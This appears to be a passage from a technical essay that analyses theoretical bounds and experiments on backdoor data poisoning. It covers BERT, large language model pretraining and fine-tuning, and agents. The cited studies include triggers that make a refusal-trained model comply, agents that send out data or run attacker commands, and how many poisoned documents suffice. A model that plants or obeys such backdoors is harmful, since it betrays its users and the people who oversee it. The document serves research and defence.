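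Repetition shrinks only the sampling term. The model must also fit the examples that contain the element, and for most common elements it cannot do this by giving them all the same label. The word "the" occurs in thousands of e-mails of both kinds, so a filter that passed every message containing it would make thousands of mistakes. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, by He, Xu and colleagues, reports that triggers are highly correlated with their target labels and proposes defending models by weakening such correlations. In the bound, that correlation allows a model to have a low error on the poisoned examples, and repetition makes the low error carry over to new ones.

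### Attack success on film reviews

To test the theorem, Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the SST-2 dataset, which has 6,920 training examples. Their triggers were a rare word and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". With 1, 5 or 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed below 50% for both triggers, and it rose with the number of poisoned examples. Another series of runs used the rare word and poisoned larger shares of the training data.

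| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.36% | 1 to 25 | Below 50% |
| 0.85% | 59 | 89.47% |
| 1% | 69 | 95.04% |
| 5% | 346 | 100% |
| 10% | 692 | 100% |
| 20% | 1,384 | 100% |

The rise fits the theorem but is only weak support for it, because almost any learner that responds to evidence would pick up a rule more reliably from 69 examples than from five. The bound also gives no usable prediction for BERT, whose model set is so large that the limit would be far above 1 in every row.

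These runs provide almost no data between 25 and 59 poisoned examples, the range in which the success rate climbs from below a half to nearly nine tenths. Wang and colleagues describe attacks with less than 1% poison as having low success rates, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 89.47% at 0.85% poison.

### Deleting the repeated elements

If a trigger must be a repeated element, a defender can search the training data for it. Bad Memorization Cleanser, a defence by Wang and colleagues, uses this idea. It first trains a model on the suspect data and lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples. It then adds each listed element to examples that lack it and checks the model's answers. If at least 85% of the answers become the same label, the method deletes every training example with that element. Finally, it trains a new model on what remains.

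The frequency threshold saves a lot of work because only 368 of the 15,104 different words in SST-2 pass it. The whole procedure took 474 seconds, compared with 127 for ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues tried the defence on three data sets, each with four kinds of trigger: a word, a sentence, a sentence structure and a style of writing. Averaged over the twelve cases, the attack success rate fell from 93.41% to 11.20%, while accuracy on clean text fell only from 92.74% to 91.89%. Most of the remaining 11% is ordinary error, since any classifier that is right about 92% of the time will sometimes give the attacker's label to a triggered input by mistake. In an extreme case, the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, the defence left the success rate at 35.66%, but a model trained with all the poison removed still gave the attacker's label to 29.87% of the triggered sentences.

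The method found the planted trigger in every run, but on one data set of offensive posts it also wrongly flagged three common insults. It can only detect repeated elements that push the model towards one label, and these insults did that without any attacker. In a test on Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions, the trigger was the name "Joe Biden" and the attacker wanted negative answers about him. Deletion cut the attack's success rate from 44.5% to zero with almost no loss of quality, but a defence of this kind also deletes honest examples that mention the name.

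Every attack in these tests put the trigger into at least 0.85% of the examples, above the threshold of 0.5%, so the tests do not show what happens below it. In the running example, 0.5% of the training set is 50 e-mails. If an attacker plants 49 and the chosen filter fits all of them, the bound for flawless models limits the attacker's error to 9.9/49, or about 20%. The theorem behind the defence can therefore guarantee a success rate of about 80% to an attacker whose trigger the defence would never examine. Lowering the threshold helps, but it gives the defence more words to check. On SST-2, a threshold of 0.25% raises the number from 368 to 717.

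### Repetition can suffice without being necessary

Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "duplicated sentence elements are necessary for successful backdoor attacks", but their theorem cannot establish this. It places an upper limit on the attacker's error, and the limit falls as repeats accumulate. Enough repeats, drawn at random and fitted by the model, are therefore sufficient for the backdoor to work on new messages. With few repeats the limit is high, but the error may still be low, so the theorem does not rule out a successful attack.

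Suppose two filters tie for the fewest mistakes on the clean training e-mails. They agree on all ordinary mail, but one of them passes any message with the attacker's phrase. Adding a single advertisement that contains the phrase and is labelled "legitimate" breaks the tie, so empirical risk minimisation chooses the filter with the backdoor. The attack then succeeds every time, even though the phrase occurs only once in the training data. The bound for m = 1 is 2.2, which is true but uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. One poisoned example also provably suffices for some standard learners, as the next section explains.

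Proving that repetition is necessary requires a lower limit on the attacker's error when there are few repeats. Such a limit exists for some learners. In the previous section's example, the company chose at random among 100 equally accurate filters, ten of which had the backdoor, using weights that favoured low empirical error. With t = 30, altering one of the 10,000 e-mails changes the log-odds of picking a backdoored filter by at most 0.006. To raise the probability from 10% to 90%, the attacker must raise the log-odds by about 4.4, which takes more than 730 poisoned e-mails. Empirical risk minimisation on a similar list may require only one. The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers every way of choosing from the model set, so it cannot imply a conclusion that holds for only some of them.

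The experiments with BERT are better evidence for necessity than the theorem is, because 25 or fewer poisoned examples never raised the success rate to 50%. But the experiments covered only one model, one data set and two triggers, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of learners.

Some attacks use a different trigger for each input, which raises the question of what counts as a repeated element. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these attacks, but maintain that in text they succeed only if the attacker also controls the training process. In images, at least, poisoning the data can be enough. Yu and colleagues tested triggers made of adversarial noise, a slight change computed for each image so that a trained network will misclassify it. The noise varied a good deal from image to image. When 1% of the training images contained a fairly strong version of it, the attack succeeded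 about 80% of the time. A defence that looks for the same element in many examples would have trouble finding this trigger.

### Whether the poisoned examples are a random sample

Wang and colleagues treat the poisoned examples as random draws from "the space of all possible samples" that contain the trigger. But defining a random draw requires a probability for each possible input, and the proof does not specify any. The natural choice is the distribution of the messages that the attacker will send later, which is also the only choice that gives the attacker a useful guarantee.

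The attacker is better placed than the company to make this premise true. The company has no control over next month's mail, but the attacker writes both the poisoned e-mails and the later ones, and can draw them from the same program.

But an attacker may have good reason to send a different kind of e-mail later. If the company's staff label the training e-mails by hand, the poisoned advertisements must be subtle enough to pass for legitimate mail, while later ones can be blatant. The bound then covers only subtle advertisements like the 100 poisoned e-mails. Suppose 30% of the later messages are of a kind that the attacker's original program never produces. The filter might block all of these, so the limit on the attacker's error rises from 0.22 to 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3, or about 0.45.

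When the premise fails, the backdoor may still work, but the attacker no longer has a guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers always put the trigger in one position, such as the end of the text, but the poisoned models also responded to it in other positions, such as the beginning. The training data contained no examples of this, so no one could have predicted it from a sampling argument. The models had learned a broader rule than the one they were shown. A filter that checks whether a phrase occurs anywhere in a message would behave the same way.

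### Clean-label poisoning

Many attackers can submit e-mails but cannot choose their labels. Such an attacker can write 100 legitimate messages, add the phrase to each, and let the company's staff correctly label them as legitimate. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The phrase appears only in examples of the target class, which here is legitimate mail.

The theorem still applies to these 100 e-mails, but its guarantee now covers only legitimate mail that contains the phrase. Suppose one filter ignores the phrase and another passes every message that has it, and both label all 100 poisoned e-mails correctly. The bound correctly guarantees that each filter will block at most 10% of future legitimate messages with the phrase. But the first filter blocks nearly all advertisements with the phrase, and the second blocks none. Because the guarantee is the same for both filters,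 the attacker can't use it to determine whether a filter will let those advertisements through.

Only poisoned e-mails that are spam count toward a guarantee about triggered spam. If all 100 poisoned e-mails are spam, the bound for flawless models is 0.10. If half are spam and half are legitimate, only 50 count and the bound is 0.20. With clean-label poisoning, none count, so there is no bound.

Wang and colleagues define memorisation by the trigger's effect on inputs that would not otherwise get the target label, but their theorem bounds the average error over all inputs that contain the trigger. A model that ignores the trigger can have a low average error if most triggered inputs belong to the target class anyway.

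Their experiments show that the gap matters. On SST-2, with a rare word as the trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when all the poisoned labels were false, and also when half of them were. With clean-label poisoning it still succeeded 96.39% of the time. Ignoring the word would also have fitted the clean-label examples, but BERT learned to treat it as evidence for the target label, even in sentences of the opposite class. This is probably because a rare word that always accompanies one label is an easy clue, and a network that weighs clues together will use it in any sentence. The finite-set bound has no term for this tendency to use easy clues.

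Removing repeated elements also worked here, reducing the attack's success rate to 10.82%, because the method does not depend on finding false labels. The five other defences in the same comparison left the rate at 87% or higher.

### Clean error under clean-label poisoning

Yu and colleagues give a theoretical account of clean-label poisoning in neural networks that classify images. One of their two main results is the bound on clean error mentioned earlier, which multiplies the error on the poisoned training set by (4 − 2α)/(1 − α). α is the poisoned share of the target class, which is larger than η, the poisoned share of the whole training set. If 5,000 of the 10,000 training e-mails are legitimate and 100 of those carry the phrase, then η is 1% and α is 2%.

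The factor comes from splitting the data by class. Let M be the number of mistakes that a network makes on the whole poisoned training set, and let s be the target class's share of clean data. The training set should contain about n(1 − s) examples of other classes, all of them untouched. Chance may have supplied somewhat fewer, so the proof uses only half that number, and it assumes that all M mistakes could fall on them. The network's error on the other classes is then at most 2M/(n(1 − s)), plus a sampling term. In the target class only a fraction 1 − α of the examples is untouched, so the corresponding limit is 2M/(ns(1 − α)). Weighting the two limits by the class shares, 1 − s and s, cancels s and gives

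(M/n) · (2 + 2/(1 − α)) = (M/n) · (4 − 2α)/(1 − α).

For α = 2% the factor is 4.04, so a training error of 3% gives a limit of about 12% before the sampling term is added. Most of that factor is an artefact of the proof, which loses a factor of two by discarding half the sample and nearly another by counting every mistake in both groups. If each mistake is counted once and the class shares in the sample are close to their true values, the factor is only 1/(1 − α), and the limit is about 3.1% plus sampling error.

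Yu and colleagues measured how much poisoning reduces clean accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 images of one class, so that α ran from 20% to 80%. The factor in the theorem grows from 4.5 to 12 over that range, but even a factor of 12 does little harm when the training error is close to zero. With nine different triggers, overall accuracy was between 90% and 92% when α was 20%, and between 88% and 90% when α was 80%. Accuracy in the poisoned class never fell below 87%.

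### How a trigger can carry over to other classes

Their other main result bounds the attacker's error, and it has to bridge the gap that the sampling argument leaves open. The ordinary bound still works for triggered inputs of the target class, because the poisoned examples are a sample of those. To get from there to triggered inputs of other classes, Yu and colleagues compare two networks, one trained on the clean data and one on the poisoned data. They require the trigger to satisfy three conditions:

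- It misleads the clean network. On triggered inputs of the target class, the average probability that the clean network gives to the target label is at most some small number a.
- It looks alike across classes. Any given pattern is at most b times as likely to be the trigger on an input of another class as on an input of the target class, with b close to 1. If every input gets the same trigger, b equals 1.
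- It acts alike with and without an input around it. Take the difference between the probabilities that the poisoned and clean networks give to the target label. On average, this difference changes by at most a small number c when one replaces a triggered input by the trigger alone.

The trigger must mislead the clean network even though the poisoned examples have correct labels. In the spam example, the attacker should pick a string of characters that an ordinary filter mistakes for a sign of spam, and put it into legitimate messages. These e-mails would neither help nor hurt a filter that ignored the string, but a filter trained only on clean mail would get them wrong. To get them right, training has to produce a filter that treats the string as a sign of legitimate mail, strongly enough to override its usual classification.

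The proof then moves from legitimate e-mails to the string alone, and from there to spam. Suppose that, on legitimate e-mails with the string, the poisoned filter gives "legitimate" an average probability of 0.98 and the clean filter gives it 0.05, a difference of 0.93. Suppose also that c is 0.04 within each class. On a message that consists of the string alone, the difference is then at least 0.89. Triggered spam contains the same string, and putting the string back into the spam lowers the difference by at most another 0.04, to no less than 0.85. The clean filter's probability cannot be negative, so the poisoned filter gives triggered spam an average probability of at least 0.85 of being legitimate. It blocks a message only when that probability is at most one half, so it can block at most 30% of triggered spam.

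The resulting limit is very sensitive to how well the network fits its training data. The company's training loss is averaged over all 10,000 e-mails. In the worst case, all of the loss comes from the 100 poisoned ones, so the average loss on those is 100 times as large. Converting samples to averages and probabilities to errors loosens the bound by a further factor of four. To limit the attacker's error to 10%, the average training loss would have to be below 0.00025, even if a, c and the sampling error were zero and b were 1. Getting every label right is not enough to ensure this, because the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

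It is also uncertain how often the condition on the trigger's effect in isolation holds. Yu and colleagues derive it for triggers that work as shortcuts, meaning patterns so simple that a linear rule can use them to tell poisoned from clean examples. The derivation assumes that the difference between the two networks responds to simple features in a particular way. They prove this assumption for linear functions and certain increasing functions of them, and rely on earlier experiments to make it plausible for deep networks.

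Their tests support the conditions as a rough guide. Each row of the table is an attack on CIFAR-10 that poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images, all 500 from the target class. A faint trigger changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255, and a strong one by at most 32. High values in the second column mean the trigger misleads a clean network, and low values in the third mean it is a good shortcut. About 10% of test images belong to the target class, so a success rate near 10% means the attack failed.

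| Trigger | Loss of a clean network on triggered images | Loss of a small network separating triggered from clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random noise, the same on every image | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Faint adversarial noise, different for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Faint shortcut noise | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Faint adversarial noise, the same on every image | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
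| Strong random noise, the same on every image | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |

In the top row, 500 exact copies of one pattern, always with the same label, had almost no effect. In the bottom row, the same number of copies of a stronger pattern succeeded nearly every time. A bound that depends only on the number of repeats and the size of the model set is the same for both attacks. A faint trigger that Yu and colleagues designed to satisfy all three conditions succeeded 93% of the time.

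They also tested an even fainter trigger of the same design, limited to 8 on the scale of 255. With 300 poisoned images, the network gave the target label to 80% of the trigger patterns when shown them alone, but to only 14% of the images that contained them. It had learned the trigger, but the ordinary content of the image usually outweighed it. The 14% success rate rose to 47% with 1,000 poisoned images, and to 86% with the original 300 and a trigger twice as strong.

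## Whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share

If the attacker's 100 e-mails are in a training set of a million instead of 10,000, their share drops from 1% to 0.01%. If the harm from poisoning is proportional to that share, it also falls by a factor of 100. But if the finite-set bound applies to the poisoned e-mails, the larger training set doesn't weaken the attack, because the bound depends on their count m, which is still 100.

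For clean error, the share is the better measure. The bounds under malicious and nasty noise grow with the noise rate η, and Halder and colleagues found that language models' clean quality falls as a power of the poisoned share. For backdoors, it is disputed whether the share or the count matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues state their theorem for the trigger's frequency but prove it for the count, and their experiment on film reviews can't separate the two because the training set had a fixed size.

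### Dividing the error by the share

If the training e-mails are independent draws from a mixture of clean and poisoned mail, the ordinary bound limits a filter's risk on the mixture. Poisoned mail makes up a fraction η of the mixture, so the attacker's error adds η times itself to that risk, and therefore

attacker's error ≤ (risk on the mixture)/η.

Dividing by the trigger's frequency in clean mail, p, made the company's guarantee for triggered inputs useless because p is almost zero. The attacker has raised the trigger's frequency to η, so the same division now gives an informative guarantee, but one that benefits the attacker.

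If the filter makes no training errors, its risk on the mixture is at most (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n. Dividing by η gives

((ln K + ln(1/δ))/n)/η = (ln K + ln(1/δ))/m,

because ηn = m. The share has cancelled. For m = 100 the limit is 9.9/100, or about 0.10, as in the direct argument from the poisoned e-mails.

With the general bound, the share does not cancel. Dividing √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) by η gives √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2mη)), which grows as the share falls even if m stays the same. The table compares the two limits for the 1,000 filters. The last column leaves out the filter's training error, which would also have to be divided by η.

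| Training e-mails | Poisoned e-mails | Share | Limit with no training errors | Limit from the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.22 |

The share still appears in the last column because we can't tell from the total error which e-mails the filter got wrong. If the filter mislabels 3% of 10,000 e-mails, those 300 mistakes could include all 100 poisoned ones. The direct argument avoids this problem because it uses only the mistakes on the poisoned e-mails.

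A published bound for backdoors has the same structure. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, use the same kind of mixture. Poisoning shifts the input by a fixed vector, the trigger, and replaces the label with the attacker's. The learner predicts the probability of a label, and the risk is the average distance between its prediction and the correct probability. If that distance is the absolute difference, then under some conditions on the data and the trigger,

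risk on triggered inputs ≤ (risk on the mixture + overlap)/η.

The overlap is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, the model has to make the same prediction for both, and more data does not help.

If the risk on the mixture shrinks like 1/n, its term in this bound shrinks like 1/m, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. If the risk shrinks like 1/√n, its term is proportional to √n/m, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples as the data set grows. Wang, Xian and colleagues conclude that a small share can make a backdoor unreliable, but an upper limit that rises as the share falls does not prove this, because the true error may be far below the limit. In their lower limit on the risk on triggered inputs, the share enters mainly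 through a power of 1 − η. That factor is close to 1 when η is 1%, so the lower limit barely rises as the share falls further.

### When training prefers the backdoor

All these limits are useful to the attacker only if training produces a model that fits the poisoned examples, and whether it does can depend on the amount of clean data. For example, when empirical risk minimisation chooses between a filter with the backdoor and one without, it picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on the training data.

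Suppose first that the backdoor makes the filter mislabel an extra 0.5% of clean e-mails. In a training set of 10,000 e-mails, that is about 50 extra mistakes, which 100 poisoned e-mails outweigh. In a training set of a million, it is about 5,000, so the attacker needs about 5,000 poisoned e-mails to outweigh them. In this case the share of poisoned e-mails matters, because the number needed grows in proportion to the training set.

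Now suppose that the two filters are equally accurate on clean mail but disagree on 1% of it. The difference between their numbers of clean mistakes is then random, with a standard deviation of √(0.01n), which is 10 for 10,000 e-mails and 100 for a million. With 100 poisoned e-mails, the backdoored filter is practically certain to be chosen in the smaller set, but is chosen only about 84% of the time in the larger one. To keep the same chance of success, the attacker has to increase the number of poisoned e-mails in proportion to √n.

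Finally, if the two filters agree on every clean e-mail, as in the attacks of Manoj and Blum, the number of clean e-mails makes no difference.

So the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs could grow like n, like √n or not at all, depending on how much the backdoor interferes with ordinary behaviour. A large neural network may be able to add a rule for a rare trigger while changing almost nothing else, in which case the number should matter more than the share. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks behave this way.

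### A near-constant number of documents

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds.

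The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, or about one document per billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's at the standard ratio.

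This is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold for the share, but in the main comparison the larger models also trained on more data. The researchers note that larger models may learn from fewer examples. The extra clean data could therefore have raised the number of poisoned examples needed, while the larger model size offset that increase.

The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem because the model size stays the same while the amount of data varies fourfold. At both ends of that range, the required number of poisoned examples was between 100 and 250, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5. That rules out growth in proportion to n, which would be fourfold, but not growth like √n, which would be twofold.

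A stronger test came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that showed it complying when a request contained a trigger. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The amount of clean data made very little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the required number grew like √n, it would have risen tenfold over this range. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

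The fine-tuning experiment did hold one ratio fixed. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They varied only the number of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the attack, but it doesn't show what happens when the amount of closely related clean data changes.

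Another experiment tested poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%. The researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples seen so far. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters. If so, the effective count is smaller than m when many poisoned examples share a batch.

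The timing of the clean data also mattered. Poison worked about equally well whether it was introduced early, halfway through or near the end of training, so earlier clean data gave no protection, but further clean training after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor. The number of clean examples is therefore not enough to judge their effect without knowing when they were used.

### Replications and other thresholds

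*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor made an AI agent send data to an outsider once the system date reached a certain year. It counted as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased.

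The balance between poisoned and clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of 36 backdoored models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the same was true of only 7 of 27. An attacker who wants the model to behave normally without the trigger therefore has to consider the number of clean examples as well as the number of poisoned ones.

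*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a smaller replication, is weaker evidence than it looks that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. It studies poisoning that makes a model reveal other people's training data. It reports that, with 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% for one model, and between 5.96% and 6.34% for another, as the fine-tuning data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This is consistent with the number being what matters. But in a test on a third model, the rate was 8.84% with 50 poisoned examples and 8.44% with 100. If halving the number has no effect, the attack is probably well past its threshold, so a moderate increase in clean data would not be expected to lower the rate even if the share mattered.

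The required number also varies widely between tasks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives thresholds for backdoors in small sets of weights that users add to an existing model. About 19 poisoned examples produced a success rate of 50%, and 23 raised it above 90%. The number needed for one backdoor can therefore stay nearly constant as the clean data grow, but no single number works for all backdoors.

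Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harder goal, which was to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the first stage of training, so the backdoor had to survive several stages of clean training that turned the models into agents. On a fixed corpus of 100 billion tokens, with a rare string as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens gave a 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.0%, where success means that at least one of 32 attempts worked. The rate was 0.8% with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned and 1.4% with 0.0005%.

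The lowest share still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. This shows that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the share matters rather than the count, because both fell together. Each reduced share also had only one run, which may explain why the lowest did slightly better than the one above it.

In their other runs, larger models were much easier to poison when trained on the same corpus. With a poisoned share of 0.1%, another trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. A similar effect could have hidden some dilution in the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained, because model size and clean data grew together in those runs.

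### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger, so the number of poisoned examples is not the only thing that matters.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They collected 5,000 lists it produced for prompts that mentioned the name Michael, none containing a German word. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had produced without the instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the copy answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise.

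Longer training does not explain this, since the same 5,000 lists had no effect even when training ran for as many steps as with the largest mixture. Increasing the poison twentyfold without adding clean data also had little effect, producing German answers at most 4.0% of the time. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of them were poisoned, and zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

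The explanation is that the poisoned examples leave open what causes the German. It could be the task of continuing numbers or the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a regression model, which predicts how much of the behaviour the trigger will transmit. With the constants they chose for illustration, and clean examples that match the poisoned ones apart from the trigger, the fraction is

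1/(1 + 1,500/m + 1,500/(50 + c)),

where m is the number of poisoned examples and c the number of clean ones. For m = 5,000 this is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. For m = 100 it never exceeds 0.07, however many clean examples there are. The formula contains two counts and no share. If the total is fixed, a middle share does best simply because it keeps both counts high.

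The experiments also show that a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. The benefit of clean data had a limit. When the poisoned share was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

The result depended on the type of clean data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. The type of clean data also mattered for an image classifier, whose 500 poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The network labelled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, but adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

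The finite-set bound does not predict this because it applies only to additional number lists for Michael, while the clean data changed how the model answered other questions.

These experiments involved fine-tuning small language models and one small image network, so they provide little evidence about pretraining. But they do undermine a common safety test, in which a company trains a model on a suspicious batch of data alone and checks it for a backdoor. Finding none does not show that the batch is harmless in a larger mixture.

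### One example with a strong trigger

The finite-set bound also leaves out the strength of a poisoned example, which is the size of the change to the pixels in images and the length of the trigger vector in a linear model. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, prove that one sufficiently strong example can plant a backdoor in linear regression and linear classification with probability close to 1. The finite-set bound is vacuous for a single poisoned example, and Peinemann and colleagues make the same criticism of bounds proportional to 1/η, which multiply the error on the mixture by n if only one example is poisoned.

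The idea is easiest to see when the clean data do not use the trigger's direction at all. Let the poisoned example have length s in that direction and a target value of 1. The learner chooses a weight w for the direction by minimising

w² + b(1 − sw)²,

where the first term discourages large weights and b sets the importance of fitting the example. The solution is w = bs/(1 + bs²). The clean examples do not appear in it, because they are all zero in this direction. With b = 1 and s = 10, the weight is about 0.1 and the model's output for the poisoned example is 0.99. The attacker can later change an output from −1 to +1 by adding a trigger of length 20. Predictions on clean data are exactly what they would have been without the poison.

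If clean data do extend in this direction, the proof requires a poisoned example whose strength grows with their total length there, which usually grows with n. The attacker does not need to know the individual training examples, but does need the size of the data set and estimates of the mean and variance of this total. Adding clean data can therefore force the attacker to use a stronger poisoned example, even when one example is still enough. A filter that records only whether a phrase occurs, as 0 or 1, caps the strength of each example, so the attacker can't offset more clean data by making one example stronger.

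The theorem also lets the attacker use a stronger trigger after training than in the training data, which is often impossible. For example, a sticker on a stop sign has to stay small, as Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They hold the trigger used after training fixed and vary only the one in the training data.

A very strong trigger gives the attacker a weak backdoor, because it makes the poisoned example so easy to fit that a small weight is enough. With b = 1, the formula for w gives a weight of 0.5 at s = 1 but only 0.1 at s = 10. A later trigger of length 1 therefore moves the output by 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

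Flynn and colleagues prove that this happens in regularised linear models when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight on the trigger has the same form, with s in the numerator and s² in the denominator. For logistic regression, the weight also peaks at a finite trigger strength. Clean accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the poison distorts the rest of the model less. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in attack success in a deep image network, with 5% of the training data poisoned and results averaged over 25 runs. The number and share of poisoned examples stayed the same throughout, so neither could have predicted the change in attack success.

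Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share η falls, using the same trigger strength s in training and in use. In a linear model, the poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ηs, and a triggered input multiplies this shift by s again. Success therefore depends on ηs², so if the share is a hundred times smaller, the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a squared feature that detects the trigger, success depends on ηs⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. In simulations based on the statistics of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

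This explains at most part of why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, though they present it as a mechanism for that result. Their theory assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples is infinite at every share. For a trigger of fixed strength, the attack still becomes less successful as the share falls. Between the smallest and largest models at the standard ratio, Souly and colleagues reduced the share more than twentyfold without changing the trigger. By the fourth-root rule, maintaining the same success would have required a trigger about twice as strong.

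### An experiment to separate count, share and strength

A decisive experiment would use one model architecture and independently vary the number of poisoned examples, the number of clean examples and the strength of the training trigger. For each amount of clean data, researchers would find the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the backdoor work. Suppose that number is 250 at first. After a hundredfold increase in clean data, it would still be 250 if only the count matters, 2,500 if the requirement grows like √n, and 25,000 if only the share matters.

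The clean data would need to come in two kinds: examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, and unrelated examples. Otherwise the first kind could strengthen the poisoning while the second dilutes it, and the two effects could cancel. The poisoned examples should be equally spread out in every run, with the same amount of clean training after the last one. Each combination needs several random seeds, since Pallakonda and colleagues saw success rates from 23% to 99.7% among four runs that differed only in the seed.

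Trigger strength is easiest to vary in an image classifier. Two series of runs could each vary the strength of the training trigger, with the trigger used after training matching it in the first series and staying fixed in the second. In the first series, the number of poisoned examples required should fall as the training trigger gets stronger. In the second, if Flynn and colleagues are right, it should fall at first and then rise again.

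## Whether the bound is tight enough for neural networks

The limits calculated for the spam filter depend on a list of only 1,000 models. Neural networks come from far longer lists, and people often object that the bound is useless for them even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Counting the possible networks

A neural network belongs to a finite set because a computer stores each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in a fixed number of bits. BERT, the language model on which Wang and colleagues tested their theorem about poisoned examples, has about 110 million parameters in its standard version. At 32 bits each, they take up 3.52 billion bits, so ln K is about 2.4 billion. For the bound to give a gap of 0.1, the training set would need ln K/0.02, or about 120 billion, examples. The film-review data set has 6,920 examples, for which the bound gives a gap of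 about 420.

The theorem itself gives a looser bound, because it counts only the poisoned examples. Its proof assumes that the model comes from a finite set but doesn't specify the set's size. With BERT's ln K and 69 poisoned reviews, enough for the attack to succeed 95% of the time, the theorem limits the attacker's error to about 4,200. With 1,384 poisoned reviews, the limit is still about 940. Even under the bound for flawless models, guaranteeing a 90% success rate would require 24 billion poisoned reviews.

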